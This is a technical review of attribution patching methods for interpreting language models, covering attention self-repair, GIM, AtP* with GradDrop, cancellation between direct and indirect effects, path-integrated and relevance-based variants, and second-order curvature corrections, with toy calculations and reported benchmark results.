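Edin and colleagues give an example of this. Three tokens have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head outputs 1. If we remove the first token's score, the softmax raises the second token's weight to 1, and the output is still 1. The same happens in reverse if we remove only the second score. If we remove both, attention moves to the third token and the output falls to 0.

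Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. Self-repair occurs when other parts of a network compensate for a part that a researcher has removed. This form fits the definition of overdetermination because both tokens are active and either alone would have been enough.

The first token's weight is as responsive as possible here, since sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) is at its maximum of 0.25. But any attention the first token loses goes to another token with the same value, so the contrast is 1 − 1 = 0 and the slope is zero too.

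Their general proof goes as follows. Take all the tokens whose weights are above some tiny threshold, and assume that they all have roughly the same g, which we can call c. These tokens have nearly all the attention, so the weights of those other than j add up to about 1 − sⱼ. The slope for aⱼ is then approximately

sⱼ · [c(1 − sⱼ) − c(1 − sⱼ)] = 0

The assumption concerns only each token's effect on the metric, not its whole value. Two tokens can carry quite different information and still be interchangeable for the output being measured.

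The AtP* correction also gives exactly zero in this example, for any change to the first token's score. This is correct for Kramár and colleagues' purpose, which is to estimate the effect of patching one component by itself, because that effect is zero here. The AtP* formulas recompute all the weights, including those of tokens whose scores did not change, so they account for the softmax's normalisation, the step that makes the weights add up to 1. Edin and colleagues describe AtP* as ignoring this step, but if it did, the estimate for removing the first token would be −0.5.

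### How common this is

To see whether language models contain such cases, Edin and colleagues looked for attention patterns in which at least two tokens contributed noticeably to the output. They removed the two largest scores separately, then together, and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate effects. If the joint effect is larger, the two scores behave like inputs to an OR gate.

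In Llama-3.2 1B, the joint effect was consistently larger on prompts from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset. Other Llama, Gemma and Qwen models gave similar results, and removing three scores in some of these models did too. Edin and colleagues conclude that attention self-repair is common across large language models.

The experiment shows that this effect exists, but gives less evidence of how often it occurs. The procedure starts with heads that contain an attention weight in the top 1 percent by importance, then keeps only those where at least two tokens have weights above 0.01 and nearly equal values of g, with a standard deviation below a tenth of their mean. When the values of g are nearly equal, the algebra already guarantees that removing one score will have little effect. Loosening the limit on the standard deviation brought in more cases, but the added ones had less self-repair.

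They also measured the effects within the head, using the sum of gₖ·sₖ, without rerunning the rest of the model. This prevents later components from compensating and confusing the comparison, but it also means the results cover only the head's contribution, one of many that determine the model's answer. Even so, the experiments come close to demonstrating overdetermination in a large language model, which Mueller had not yet seen done, though only for a single head's output.

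### Three changes to the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' remedy is GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), which runs the model normally and then changes how the gradient passes back through it in three places.

The change aimed at attention self-repair is a higher softmax temperature. Dividing every score by a temperature T before the softmax makes the weights more even when T is above 1. GIM keeps T = 1 in the forward pass, so the model's output doesn't change, then recomputes the weights with T = 2 for the slope formula. This gives a little more weight to tokens that had almost no attention. If their g differs from that of the redundant tokens, the contrast is no longer close to zero.

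A second change deals with layer normalisation, which divides activations by a measure of their spread. Removing a component can reduce the spread, which scales up everything that remains. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) isolated this effect in Pythia-160M by removing a head in the last attention layer. No later head or neuron could respond to the removal, so any repair had to come from normalisation.

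They found that scaling by a factor as small as 1.02 can cause self-repair. Suppose a head adds 0.2 to a lead of 10. Removing it leaves 9.8, and scaling that up by 2 percent brings the lead back to 9.996. GIM prevents this by treating the spread as a constant in the backward pass. Nanda had recommended the same for attribution patching, particularly when patching large components.

The third change, gradient normalisation, comes from AttnLRP, an earlier set of backpropagation rules by Achtibat and colleagues. For a product x·y, multiplying each input by its gradient gives x·y for both, so their attributions sum to twice the output. GIM therefore halves the gradient at three kinds of product: attention weights times values, queries times keys, and the products in the gated layers between attention layers. A gradient passing back to a query or key goes through two of these products, so it is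 reduced to a quarter. In a later version of their paper, Edin and colleagues call this rule an oversimplification.

### Faithfulness

In the word-replacement tests, GIM clearly beat DeepLIFT and integrated gradients but did only slightly better than AttnLRP. Averaged over five Llama and Qwen models and four datasets (FEVER, SciFact, HateXplain and tweets), GIM and AttnLRP both scored 0.68 on comprehensiveness. On sufficiency, where lower scores are better, GIM scored 0.42 and AttnLRP 0.44.

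Edin and colleagues also tested internal components by replacing activations with their layer's average. In Llama-3.2 1B, GIM did best in the early layers, while integrated gradients was slightly ahead in the middle and late ones. This comparison included the softmax correction from AtP*. GIM's changes mostly affect attention, and they suggest that it leads in early layers because models rely on attention most there.

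The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests whether a method can find the small set of connections that a model needs for a task. One of its measures is how far the behaviour of that set is from that of the full model, where 0 is best. GIM averaged 0.07, the same as a version of integrated gradients, while plain attribution patching for connections scored 0.08. Edin and colleagues object to this measure because it penalises methods for finding components that work against the correct answer. They prefer MIB's other main measure, which rewards finding components that help.

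Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reran GIM as a baseline in *Matryoshka attribution*, and their own method beat every baseline on that measure. It scored 5.6 on the benchmark's official leaderboard, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method is trained to rank components so that the top ones preserve the model's output when all the others are patched at once. Because training tests components in sets, it can detect redundancy that separate tests miss. Arora and colleagues also point out that the benchmark's measure gives most of its weight to large sets, and that even a random ranking scores about 0.25.

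### What each change contributes

Edin and colleagues tested each change alone and tried a range of temperatures with the other two changes in place. The table shows their scores averaged over five models (Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B, and Qwen-2.5 1.5B and 3B) and four datasets (FEVER, SciFact, film reviews and tweets).

| Changes to the gradient | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
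|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Temperature of 2 only | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Frozen layer normalisation only | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Gradient normalisation only | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Frozen layer normalisation and gradient normalisation | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| All three, temperature of 2 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| All three, temperature of 10 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

The two kinds of normalisation account for nearly all the improvement, and they work much better together than separately. The temperature, the only change aimed at attention self-repair, adds about 0.01 on each measure.

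The results behind that average differed by model. A temperature of 2 improved both measures on all four datasets for Llama-3.2 1B and Qwen-2.5 3B. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, it made sufficiency worse on all four and lowered comprehensiveness on FEVER from 0.62 to 0.51. This model's gradients were about a hundred times larger than the other models', but Edin and colleagues could not show that this caused the worse results.

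A temperature of 10 makes the backward pass treat attention as far more evenly spread than it was, yet the scores hardly fall. Either the slopes through the softmax have little influence on how these methods rank words, or the measures don't detect errors in those slopes very well.

### What justifies the temperature

Edin and colleagues defend giving credit to redundant tokens with Pearl's example of overdetermination, a firing squad in which two soldiers fire fatal shots at the same moment and both are fully responsible. They would not extend this to preemption, where a backup begins to contribute only after the other cause is removed. Even if Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have died of cancer had he not been assassinated, we would not say that cancer was a cause of his death in 1914.

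Halpern's 2015 definition supports giving credit to both tokens in the example. If we hold the second token's weight at its actual value, 0.5, and remove the first token's score, the output falls from 1 to 0.5. The first token's score is therefore a cause of the output being 1, not just part of a cause, and the same is true of the second's. The forest fire example gave a different result because the match, at its actual value, was already enough to start the fire, whereas each token supplies the full output only after the other's removal raises its weight.

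The argument above supports giving each token a credit of 0.5. It is not a reason to raise the temperature, because doing so does not produce that amount. If the third token's weight is exactly 0, as in the original example, changing the temperature makes no difference, because the only tokens with any weight still have the same value.

A softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0 to a token with a finite score, so the next table uses scores of 10, 10 and 0 for the three tokens, which give almost the same weights as before. Each patch changes a score from 10 to −10. The first row is the earlier case of a dominant token, with scores of 10 and 0 and values of 1 and 0. The last column applies only GIM's temperature change, not its other two changes.

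| Patch | Exact effect | Gradient | AtP* correction | Gradient with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant token | −0.9999 | −0.0009 | −0.9999 | −0.13 |
| One of two redundant tokens | −0.00002 | −0.0002 | −0.00002 | −0.03 |
| Both redundant tokens (estimates added) | −0.9999 | −0.0005 | −0.00005 | −0.07 |

The temperature makes the slope for a redundant token about 150 times larger, but the two estimates still add up to only 7 percent of the joint effect. It improves the estimate more for the dominant token, which was not redundant.

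The amount of credit also depends on a token that contributed almost nothing. If the third token's score is 5 instead of 0, each redundant token's slope at T = 2 becomes 11 times larger, although the head's output barely changes. In other cases, a higher temperature reduces credit that was deserved. Suppose one useful token scores 8 and 999 irrelevant tokens score 0. The useful token's weight is 0.75 in the forward pass but only 0.05 at T = 2, and its slope falls to about a quarter of its original value.

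The case for a temperature of 2 is therefore mostly empirical. Edin and colleagues chose it because it worked well for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets, and they later found that the best temperature varied between models and datasets. They admit they can't show that the gains in faithfulness come from correcting self-repair, since the temperature also changes the gradient in other ways. Zhang and Wang (*When Attribution Patching Lies*, 2026) add that both GIM and AtP* correct only for curvature close to the patched component, while most of the error in attribution patching arises later in the network.

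A more direct way to give each token its 0.5 would be to treat the softmax's denominator as a constant in the backward pass, as GIM treats the spread in layer normalisation. The slope for each score would then be sⱼ·gⱼ, which is 0.5 for both redundant tokens whatever the third token's score. But these slopes would wrongly imply that adding the same amount to every score changes the output, when it leaves all the weights unchanged.

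## Cancellation between direct and indirect effects

The AtP* correction for queries and keys deals with gradients that are small because the softmax is saturated. Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching can also miss an important component without saturation. A component can increase the output through one route and decrease it through another. If the two effects nearly cancel, a small error in estimating either one can reduce the estimated net effect to zero.

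### Two routes to the output

A component's contribution to the residual stream affects the output both directly and through the later layers that take it as input. The direct effect of patching a component is the change in the output when all later layers are frozen at their clean values. The total effect, which activation patching measures, is the change when the later layers are recomputed. The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect.

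Suppose the metric is the model's loss on "Rome", which rises as the probability of "Rome" falls. Patching one attention head directly raises the loss by 1.00. But a later layer had been offsetting that head's output and now offsets less, which lowers the loss by 0.95. The total effect is 0.05. Now suppose attribution patching estimates the direct effect exactly but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5 percent, giving −0.9975. The estimated total is then 0.0025, one twentieth of the true value.

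| Error in the indirect estimate | Direct | Indirect | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | −0.9500 | 0.0500 |
| 5% too small | 1.00 | −0.9025 | 0.0975 |
| 5% too large | 1.00 | −0.9975 | 0.0025 |
| 10% too large | 1.00 | −1.0450 | −0.0450 |

The 10 percent error matters less than the 5 percent one, because Kramár and colleagues rank components by absolute size and −0.045 is nearly as large as 0.05. The estimate is at least ten times too small only if the error is between about 4.7 and 5.8 percent. This is unlikely for any one component, but a large model has enough components for it to happen to a few.

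An error of 5 percent is small for this method. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), compared estimated and exact effects for the connections between components. The estimates tended to be about twice the exact effects and correlated fairly weakly with them (R² = 0.27). As Zhang and Wang found, most of the error arises later in the network, which here is the indirect term.

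Language models contain effects that oppose each other. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, and compared each layer's direct effect on the model's top answer with the total effect of replacing that layer's output. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also rely on the layer's output. In the paper's examples, attention layers raised the answer's score and late MLP layers (the layers of neurons that alternate with attention) lowered it. When the researchers removed one of those attention layers, the MLP layers lowered the score less.

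### When a small net effect hides a cause

Cancellation and overdetermination can both give a component a score near zero. But in the "Rome" example, unlike in the capped sum, nothing else can do what the head does. The head's score is low because its own influences oppose each other. Its exact effect is small but not zero, so a single exact patch would detect it.

The figure of 0.05 is the right answer for a researcher who wants to predict the result of disabling the head. It is not enough to explain how the network computes its output, because it doesn't show that a later layer removes most of a contribution of 1.00.

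Halpern's 2015 definition supports the second researcher's view. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the head would fail the but-for test. But with the later layer held at its actual value, changing the head would still change the loss by 1.00, so the head is a cause of the loss's actual value under this definition.

The same device identified Suzy as the cause when her rock reached the bottle before Billy's. Her throw has a direct effect, because her rock breaks the bottle, and an indirect effect, because it stops Billy's rock from doing so. Removing the throw removes both effects, and the bottle breaks anyway. So preemption can also appear as cancellation. To identify it, a researcher has to look beyond the two effects and check whether a later component produces the head's effect in its place, as Billy's rock does for Suzy's, or only stops counteracting that effect. McGrath and colleagues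 saw both when they removed one attention layer. A later attention layer contributed more to the answer, and the late MLP layers suppressed it less.

Social scientists call this pattern suppression or inconsistent mediation. *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown* reports a direct effect of −0.18 and an indirect effect of 0.20 between a measure of parents' psychology and a measure of their children's emotions. The total effect, 0.02, was not statistically significant, although the indirect effect was. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* attributes the lack of a total effect on older adults' mental health to paths that work in opposite directions. Researchers had to infer the separate paths in these studies from survey data, whereas a researcher with access to a neural network can cut one path and measure the other.

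### GradDrop

AtP* includes a procedure, GradDrop, that cuts the paths one layer at a time. For a model with L layers, it works as follows.

1. Run both prompts and save the activations, as in ordinary attribution patching.
2. Pick a layer, and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream set to zero.
3. Multiply each component's slope by the size of its patch and take the absolute value.
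4. Do this for every layer, average the L results for each component, and multiply by L/(L − 1).

If Î_ℓ(n) is the estimate for component n with layer ℓ dropped, its score is

(1/(L − 1)) · Σ_ℓ |Î_ℓ(n)|

Setting the gradient to zero is equivalent to freezing the layer at its clean output. The rescaling corrects for the one estimate out of L that is always zero, which is the one that drops the component's own layer. Without the rescaling, every score would be slightly too low.

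Suppose the head from the "Rome" example is in a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, and a single later layer produces the whole indirect effect. Dropping the head's own layer gives 0, dropping that later layer gives 1.00, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.0025. The score is (1.00 + 34 × 0.0025)/35, or about 0.031, which is twelve times the original estimate and close to the true effect of 0.05.

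However, the closeness is a coincidence. If the true total had been 0.0001, with the same estimates for the two routes, the score would still have been 0.031. GradDrop raises a component's score, here by about 0.9975/35, when its routes oppose each other, whether or not the exact total is large. This suits a filter, where an inflated score does little harm, but it does not make the score a better estimate of the effect.

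The extra credit also shrinks as models get deeper, because the average includes more layers that make no difference. GradDrop can't separate two opposing routes through the same layer, because it drops the whole layer. DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule separates positive from negative contributions only within a single neuron.

For a model with L layers, GradDrop needs L more backward passes than attribution patching, though reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2. With 36 layers, that is 18.5 extra backward passes instead of 36. GradDrop does not need to repeat the forward passes.

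### Evidence that cancellation was the problem

Kramár and colleagues tested GradDrop on the neurons of Pythia-12B, using the prompts about Barcelona and Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst-missed neurons. To check whether cancellation had caused the misses, they divided the size of each neuron's direct effect by the size of its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means indirect effects cancel most of the direct effect. The head in the "Rome" example has a ratio of 20.

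The three neurons that GradDrop helped most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect, and 0 among all neurons, because most sit at earlier positions in the prompt and have no direct connection to the output. The first two neurons therefore fit the explanation well. The third has no direct effect to cancel, but two indirect routes through different layers may have opposed each other, which GradDrop would also reveal.

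The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation varies from pair to pair. Suppose a head's direct effect is 1.00 on all ten pairs, and its indirect effect is −0.95 on one pair and −0.60 on the other nine. If attribution patching overestimates the size of every indirect effect by 5 percent, its estimate of the total effect is one-twentieth of the true value on the first pair and 7.5 percent too low on the others. The average estimate is 0.333, against a true average of 0.365, so the head keeps roughly its proper rank.

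Effects can also cancel when they are averaged across prompts, if a component raises the loss on some prompts and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues found that this happens often, so they take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* later tested the method on neurons in three layers of Gemma-2-9B, with 30 prompts per task. The procedure ranks the 14,336 neurons in a layer, patches the top few exactly, and keeps the estimates for the rest. The error in this table is the sum of the remaining errors divided by the sum of the true effects.

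| Task | Error, plain ranking | Error, AtP* ranking | Seconds per layer, plain / AtP* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying a name | 1.292% | 1.286% | 2.61 / 3.46 |
| Completing a fact | 1.725% | 1.721% | 1.29 / 2.69 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.909% | 0.898% | 1.67 / 2.62 |

AtP* took up to twice as long and barely reduced the error, which is good evidence that cancellation contributes little to the total error. It is weaker evidence about whether GradDrop is worth running to find a few important neurons, since recovering three out of 14,336 would hardly change the total.

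### How well AtP* finds important components

Kramár and colleagues evaluated AtP* as a whole on four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They tested neurons separately from attention components (queries, keys, values and head outputs). The metric was the loss on the clean prompt's next word.

Besides the Barcelona prompts, they used a pair in which the model must work out who receives a drink, and a pair of unrelated passages from a large text collection. They also used two larger sets, one of 120 pairs built from six names and one of 100 pairs in which the model chooses between "a" and "an".

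Their measure, the cost of verified recall, is the number of forward passes needed to find the K components with the largest true effects. This includes the passes used to compute the estimates and to patch components exactly, from the top of the ranking down, until all K are found. A perfect ranking would require K exact patches. If the three most important components are ranked 1, 2 and 400, finding the top two takes 2 patches but finding all three takes 400, so one badly ranked component can dominate the result.

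Attribution patching beat all the alternatives tested, which included patching in random order, patching random subsets, and patching fixed blocks of components and then searching the blocks with the largest effects. AtP* did better still. When only 90 percent of the top components had to be found, the compute required fell enough to show that the remaining misses were a small minority. The methods were only somewhat less effective on the unrelated passages, so their success doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts.

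AtP* looked worse than attribution patching with only the query-key correction on a summary of compute across different values of K, because GradDrop requires extra compute up front. On the set of name prompts, AtP* also did notably worse in the denoising direction than in the noising direction, and Kramár and colleagues could not explain why.

Their recommendations depend on what the researcher is patching and on how many prompts.

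| Components | One prompt pair | Many prompt pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Attention components | AtP* | Attribution patching with the query-key correction |
| Neurons | AtP* | Plain attribution patching |
| Whole layers | Exact patching, or blocks if that costs too much | Exact patching, or random subsets if that costs too much |

GradDrop is left out when connections are scored instead of components. Opposing routes then appear as different connections with their own scores, so there is less need to separate them.

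The benchmark throughout is the effect of patching a single component. By this benchmark, a method is correct to rank a redundant component last if patching it alone changes nothing. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge this limit, citing McGrath and colleagues. They say that components whose removal triggers compensation could count as further misses that their measure doesn't record. They expect GradDrop to help with some of these, because one of its estimates leaves out the compensating layer.

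They also question whether anyone needs a fast approximation to find such components, since calculating direct effects for every component takes little compute. But direct effects can't replace the benchmark either, because a component at an earlier position in the prompt has no direct effect on the next word, however much later layers rely on it.

### Putting a limit on what the ranking missed

AtP* can still miss components, and checking them all exactly would use the compute it is meant to save. Kramár and colleagues therefore propose a test that puts an upper limit on the effect of any component ranked below a cutoff, such as the top 1,024.

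The test patches many components at once. Each run patches a random subset that includes each component with a small probability p, set at 0.01 or 0.03. After many runs, the test takes the average effect of the subsets that contain a given component and subtracts the average effect of those that don't. If effects roughly add up, the difference estimates that component's own effect, and every run provides evidence about every component.

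They then pick a threshold θ and use Welch's t-test to try to reject the hypothesis that a component's effect is at least θ, whereas the usual hypothesis to reject is that there is no effect. The upper limit is the smallest θ that they can reject for every component outside the top of the ranking, at a chosen confidence level such as 99 percent.

In one of their two examples, the limit reflected the largest missed effect fairly early. The other had no large missed effect, and the limit kept falling as they added runs. The test takes relatively little compute for large sets of prompts because each run can use a different randomly chosen pair.

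Effects do not always add up, and Kramár and colleagues work out what happens when pairs of components interact. Let I(n) be the exact effect of patching n alone, and let σ(n, n′) be the extra effect of patching n and n′ together, beyond the sum of their separate effects. The expected estimate is

I(n) + p · Σ σ(n, n′)

where the sum covers all the other components. They treat the second term as a bias, and a small p keeps it small. But this is the term that contains any redundancy. For each input of the capped sum at (1, 1), I is 0 and σ is −1. With p = 0.01, the expected estimate for each input is −0.01. The test could therefore correctly rule out any missed single-component effect above 0.05 even though two of the missed components, removed together, would take away the entire output.

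## How closely corrected estimates match the exact single-component test

AtP* corrects attribution patching for saturated attention and cancellation, bringing its estimates closer to the exact effect of patching one component. Other methods are designed to reduce the error whatever its source.

The error can be severe. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of only 0.006 between estimated and exact effects for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) in π0.5, a model that turns images and written instructions into robot actions. For one type of input change, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the exact effect was negative.

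### Path integration in language models

Attribution patching uses the slope at one point, so an obvious improvement is to average slopes along a path, as integrated gradients does. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, did this for connections between components and called the method EAP-IG. The plain version, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores the connection from component u to component v by multiplying the change in u's output by the slope of the loss with respect to v's input. EAP-IG replaces that slope with an average:

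(zᵤ′ − zᵤ) · (1/m) · Σₖ ∂L(e′ + (k/m)(e − e′))/∂zᵥ, for k = 1 to m

Here zᵤ and zᵤ′ are u's clean and corrupted outputs, zᵥ is v's input, and L is the loss. The clean and corrupted prompts enter the model as lists of numbers, e and e′, and each step runs the model on a blend of the two. Five steps were enough, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

The averaging is essential for KL divergence, a common metric that measures how far the patched model's predictions are from the original ones. On the clean prompt the divergence is zero, its minimum, so every slope is zero and EAP gives every connection a score of zero. The slopes are zero for the same reason that a² has zero slope at a = 0, which involves neither saturation nor redundancy. On blended prompts the slopes are no longer zero.

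Hanna and colleagues tested the scores on six tasks with GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 connections. For each task, they used the scores to select a circuit, a small set of connections meant to produce the behaviour by itself. They patched all the other connections at once and measured faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survived. On the task of naming a country from its capital, EAP-IG's circuits scored at least 0.2 higher on faithfulness than EAP's at every size. On the task of making verbs agree with their subjects, EAP's circuits preserved none of the behaviour until they had 1,000 connections, partly because they lacked the connection from the word embeddings to the first MLP layer.

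EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than EAP, but its scores were more accurate only by some measures. They correlated above 0.8 with the exact effects on every task, higher than EAP's. But their total error was not consistently lower, and EAP-IG's ranking of all connections agreed less well with the exact ranking. Its ranking was generally better only among the top 50 or so connections, which matter most for building a small circuit.

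The path helps explain this. Zhang and Wang distinguish EAP-IG from a version of integrated gradients that moves one attention head from its clean to its corrupted value while everything else stays clean. By completeness, that version gives the head's exact effect with enough points. EAP-IG changes the whole prompt, so every component moves at once. For the smooth OR at (1, 1), moving one input at a time gives each input an attribution of zero, while moving both together gives each 1/2. Some of what counts as EAP-IG's error could therefore be credit for redundant connections, although the experiments did not test for this.

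Exact scores also did not always produce the best circuit. On a task where GPT-2 named the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 connections, while circuits built from exact single-connection effects did less well. Hanna and colleagues caution that the EAP-IG circuit may have left out attention heads that make the right answer less likely.

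### A path that avoids flat stretches

Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, looked at the slopes along EAP-IG's path for one connection in GPT-2. The slope was close to zero in the first and last fifths of the path, so only the middle contributed much to the score. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses a path that depends on the model. It starts from the clean activation and repeatedly steps in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. The score is the average slope at the points along this path, multiplied by the difference between the clean and corrupted activations.

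The table compares circuits that keep 2.5 percent of GPT-2 small's connections. In the name task, the model reads an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John gives something away, and must name "Mary" as the recipient. In the year task, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. A faithfulness of 100 percent means the circuit performs as well as the full model.

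| Method | Faithfulness, names | Seconds | Faithfulness, years | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 12.6 | 96.3% | 11.7 |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 | 97.6% | 44.3 |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 | 99.8% | 210.7 |

The improvement on the name task is large, but it doesn't show that the scores are closer to exact effects. Zhang and colleagues measured the circuits' faithfulness and their overlap with circuits that researchers had found by hand, not the error in individual scores.

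The way these methods compute scores also gives reason to expect such errors. The flat parts of a path belong in the integral, so sampling only the steep part can give an input too much credit, as integrated decision gradients does for 1 − ReLU(1 − x). EAP-GP also multiplies slopes from a curved path by a straight-line difference, so its scores need not add up to the change in output. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits less faithful, whereas a good approximation to an integral should improve with more steps.

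### Relevance patching

Relevance patching (RelP) takes as much compute as attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from an older method, layer-wise relevance propagation. These coefficients are calculated as if attention weights and the scaling in layer normalisation were constants.

RelP also changes how credit passes through neurons. Many language models use a smooth version of ReLU called GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on x. RelP treats that factor as a constant, so the neuron's coefficient is its output divided by its input. This is the same as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference of zero, and avoids relying on the slope at a single point.

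Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP with exact patching on 100 pairs of prompts for the name task, using eight models. With RelP, the correlation with exact patching for GPT-2 Large's MLP outputs rose from 0.006 to 0.956. The gains for attention outputs were smaller. Because RelP treats attention weights as constants, it gives a component no credit for changing where a later head attends. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so scores that were all twice the exact effect would still have a correlation of 1.

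### Correcting for curvature

Taylor's theorem also gives a direct way to improve the estimate, which is to keep one more term. Zhang and Wang write the error of attribution patching, the exact effect minus the estimate, as

E = ½·δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, is the table of the metric's second derivatives with respect to the numbers in that activation. For a single number, the first part is just ½δ²·f″(a). It corrects for the curvature at the starting point, and Φ(δ) is whatever error remains.

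Storing the whole table would take far too much memory, but the correction only needs the table's product with δ. A researcher can compute this Hessian-vector product as follows.

1. Run the backward pass to get the gradient g, and keep the record of how the software calculated it.
2. Multiply g by δ coordinate by coordinate and add up the products, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ.
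4. Multiply Hδ by δ in the same way, halve the result and add it to the original estimate.

In practice, the extra backward pass made the calculation take about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. The correction assumes that the curvature stays the same over the whole patch. To handle curvature that changes, the multi-step version divides the patch into K equal parts and recalculates the slope and curvature at the start of each. Doubling K cuts the upper limit on the remaining error to a quarter.

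| Patch | Gradient only | One corrected step | Five corrected steps | Exact effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a², a from 2 to 0 | −8 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x from 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| Sigmoid, input from 10 to 0 | −0.00045 | −0.0027 | −0.45 | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid, input from 2 to −10 | −1.26 | −7.0 | −0.91 | −0.88 |

In the second and third rows, the function is saturated at the starting point, so its curvature there is also zero or tiny, and a single correction hardly helps. Five steps recover most of the effect because the later steps start outside the flat region. In the last row, a single step extends a strong curvature much too far and gives −7.0, which is impossible for a function whose output stays between 0 and 1.

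To decide which components to correct, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate. This reliability score is 0.5 for the first row of the table and 5 for the third. In a test on Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 percent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. But it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only about a third of those had errors that large. A high score suggests that the estimate is wrong, but one step may not fix it.

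### Results on attention heads

Zhang and Wang's main measure is the average error on the five components with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of the exact effects. The next table shows part of their results for attention heads.

| Model and task | AtP | One step | Five steps | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | 30.56% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, years | 19.51% | 7.75% | 6.51% | 21.17% |
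| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | 71.35% |
| GPT-2, names | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 54.71% |
| GPT-2, years | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% | 41.35% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 34.07% |

Five steps cut the error on Llama's name task by 82 percent. On Pythia-410M, the error more than doubled after one step but fell below its original level after five. The increase after one step is the overshoot shown in the last row of the toy table.

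In GPT-2's name task, head L4H11, which detects repeated words, has the seventh-largest exact effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated this effect as 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, low enough for a researcher to leave it out of a circuit. One corrected step raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so the threshold would have flagged it.

The correction barely helped with facts, where the error on Llama stayed near 50 percent. Surprisingly, integrated gradients applied to one head at a time did no better on the smaller models, though this method should converge on the exact effect. With ten points, its error on Pythia-410M's facts was 64 percent. On Pythia-410M's name task, increasing the number of points from 10 to 35 raised the error from 17.26 to 18.47 percent. More points should reduce error caused by curvature along the path, so part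 of the error probably has another source.

With equal compute, five-step correction and integrated gradients run on one head at a time were statistically tied on seven of nine tasks, and the correction did better on the other two. The correction's main advantage is that it scales better to models with many heads. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with ten points needs 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task.

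### Error from later layers

A patched neuron can add to the error through its own activation function or through the layers that respond to it. Zhang and Wang found that the second derivative of the network's output was 2 to 66 times larger than that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting estimates with the activation function's second derivative produced errors above 750 percent, which was worse than no correction.

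They conclude that AtP* and GIM can't remove most of the error because both methods correct only for local curvature. This describes AtP* well, since its softmax correction relies on the ordinary gradient for everything after the corrected attention head. It fits GIM less well, since GIM changes how the gradient passes through every later attention and normalisation layer. But GIM makes the same changes whatever the size and direction of the patch, so it can't account for the curvature along a particular patch.

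Incomplete corrections can still be useful. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a typical error of 4.4 percent for attention heads and 35.2 percent for neurons. The errors were 2.9 and 33.8 percent with AtP*, 2.6 and 31.4 percent with GIM, and 1.0 and 11.7 percent with one second-order step. The AtP* figures are only a rough guide, because Zhang and Wang wrote their own version and describe its GradDrop step differently from Kramár and colleagues. The test also patched the heads' outputs, whereas the AtP* softmax correction is for queries and keys.

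### Learning from a few exact measurements

The second-order correction predicts the error with calculus. Guided-AP, the method in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, instead measures the error on some components and uses those measurements to estimate it for the rest.

On a single prompt, the procedure first patches a small sample of components exactly, drawn equally from those with large, medium and small estimates. It then adds the sample's median error to every unchecked estimate. For example, if the sampled errors are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.9, it adds 0.02 to each unchecked estimate. It uses the remaining exact patches on the components with the largest estimates.

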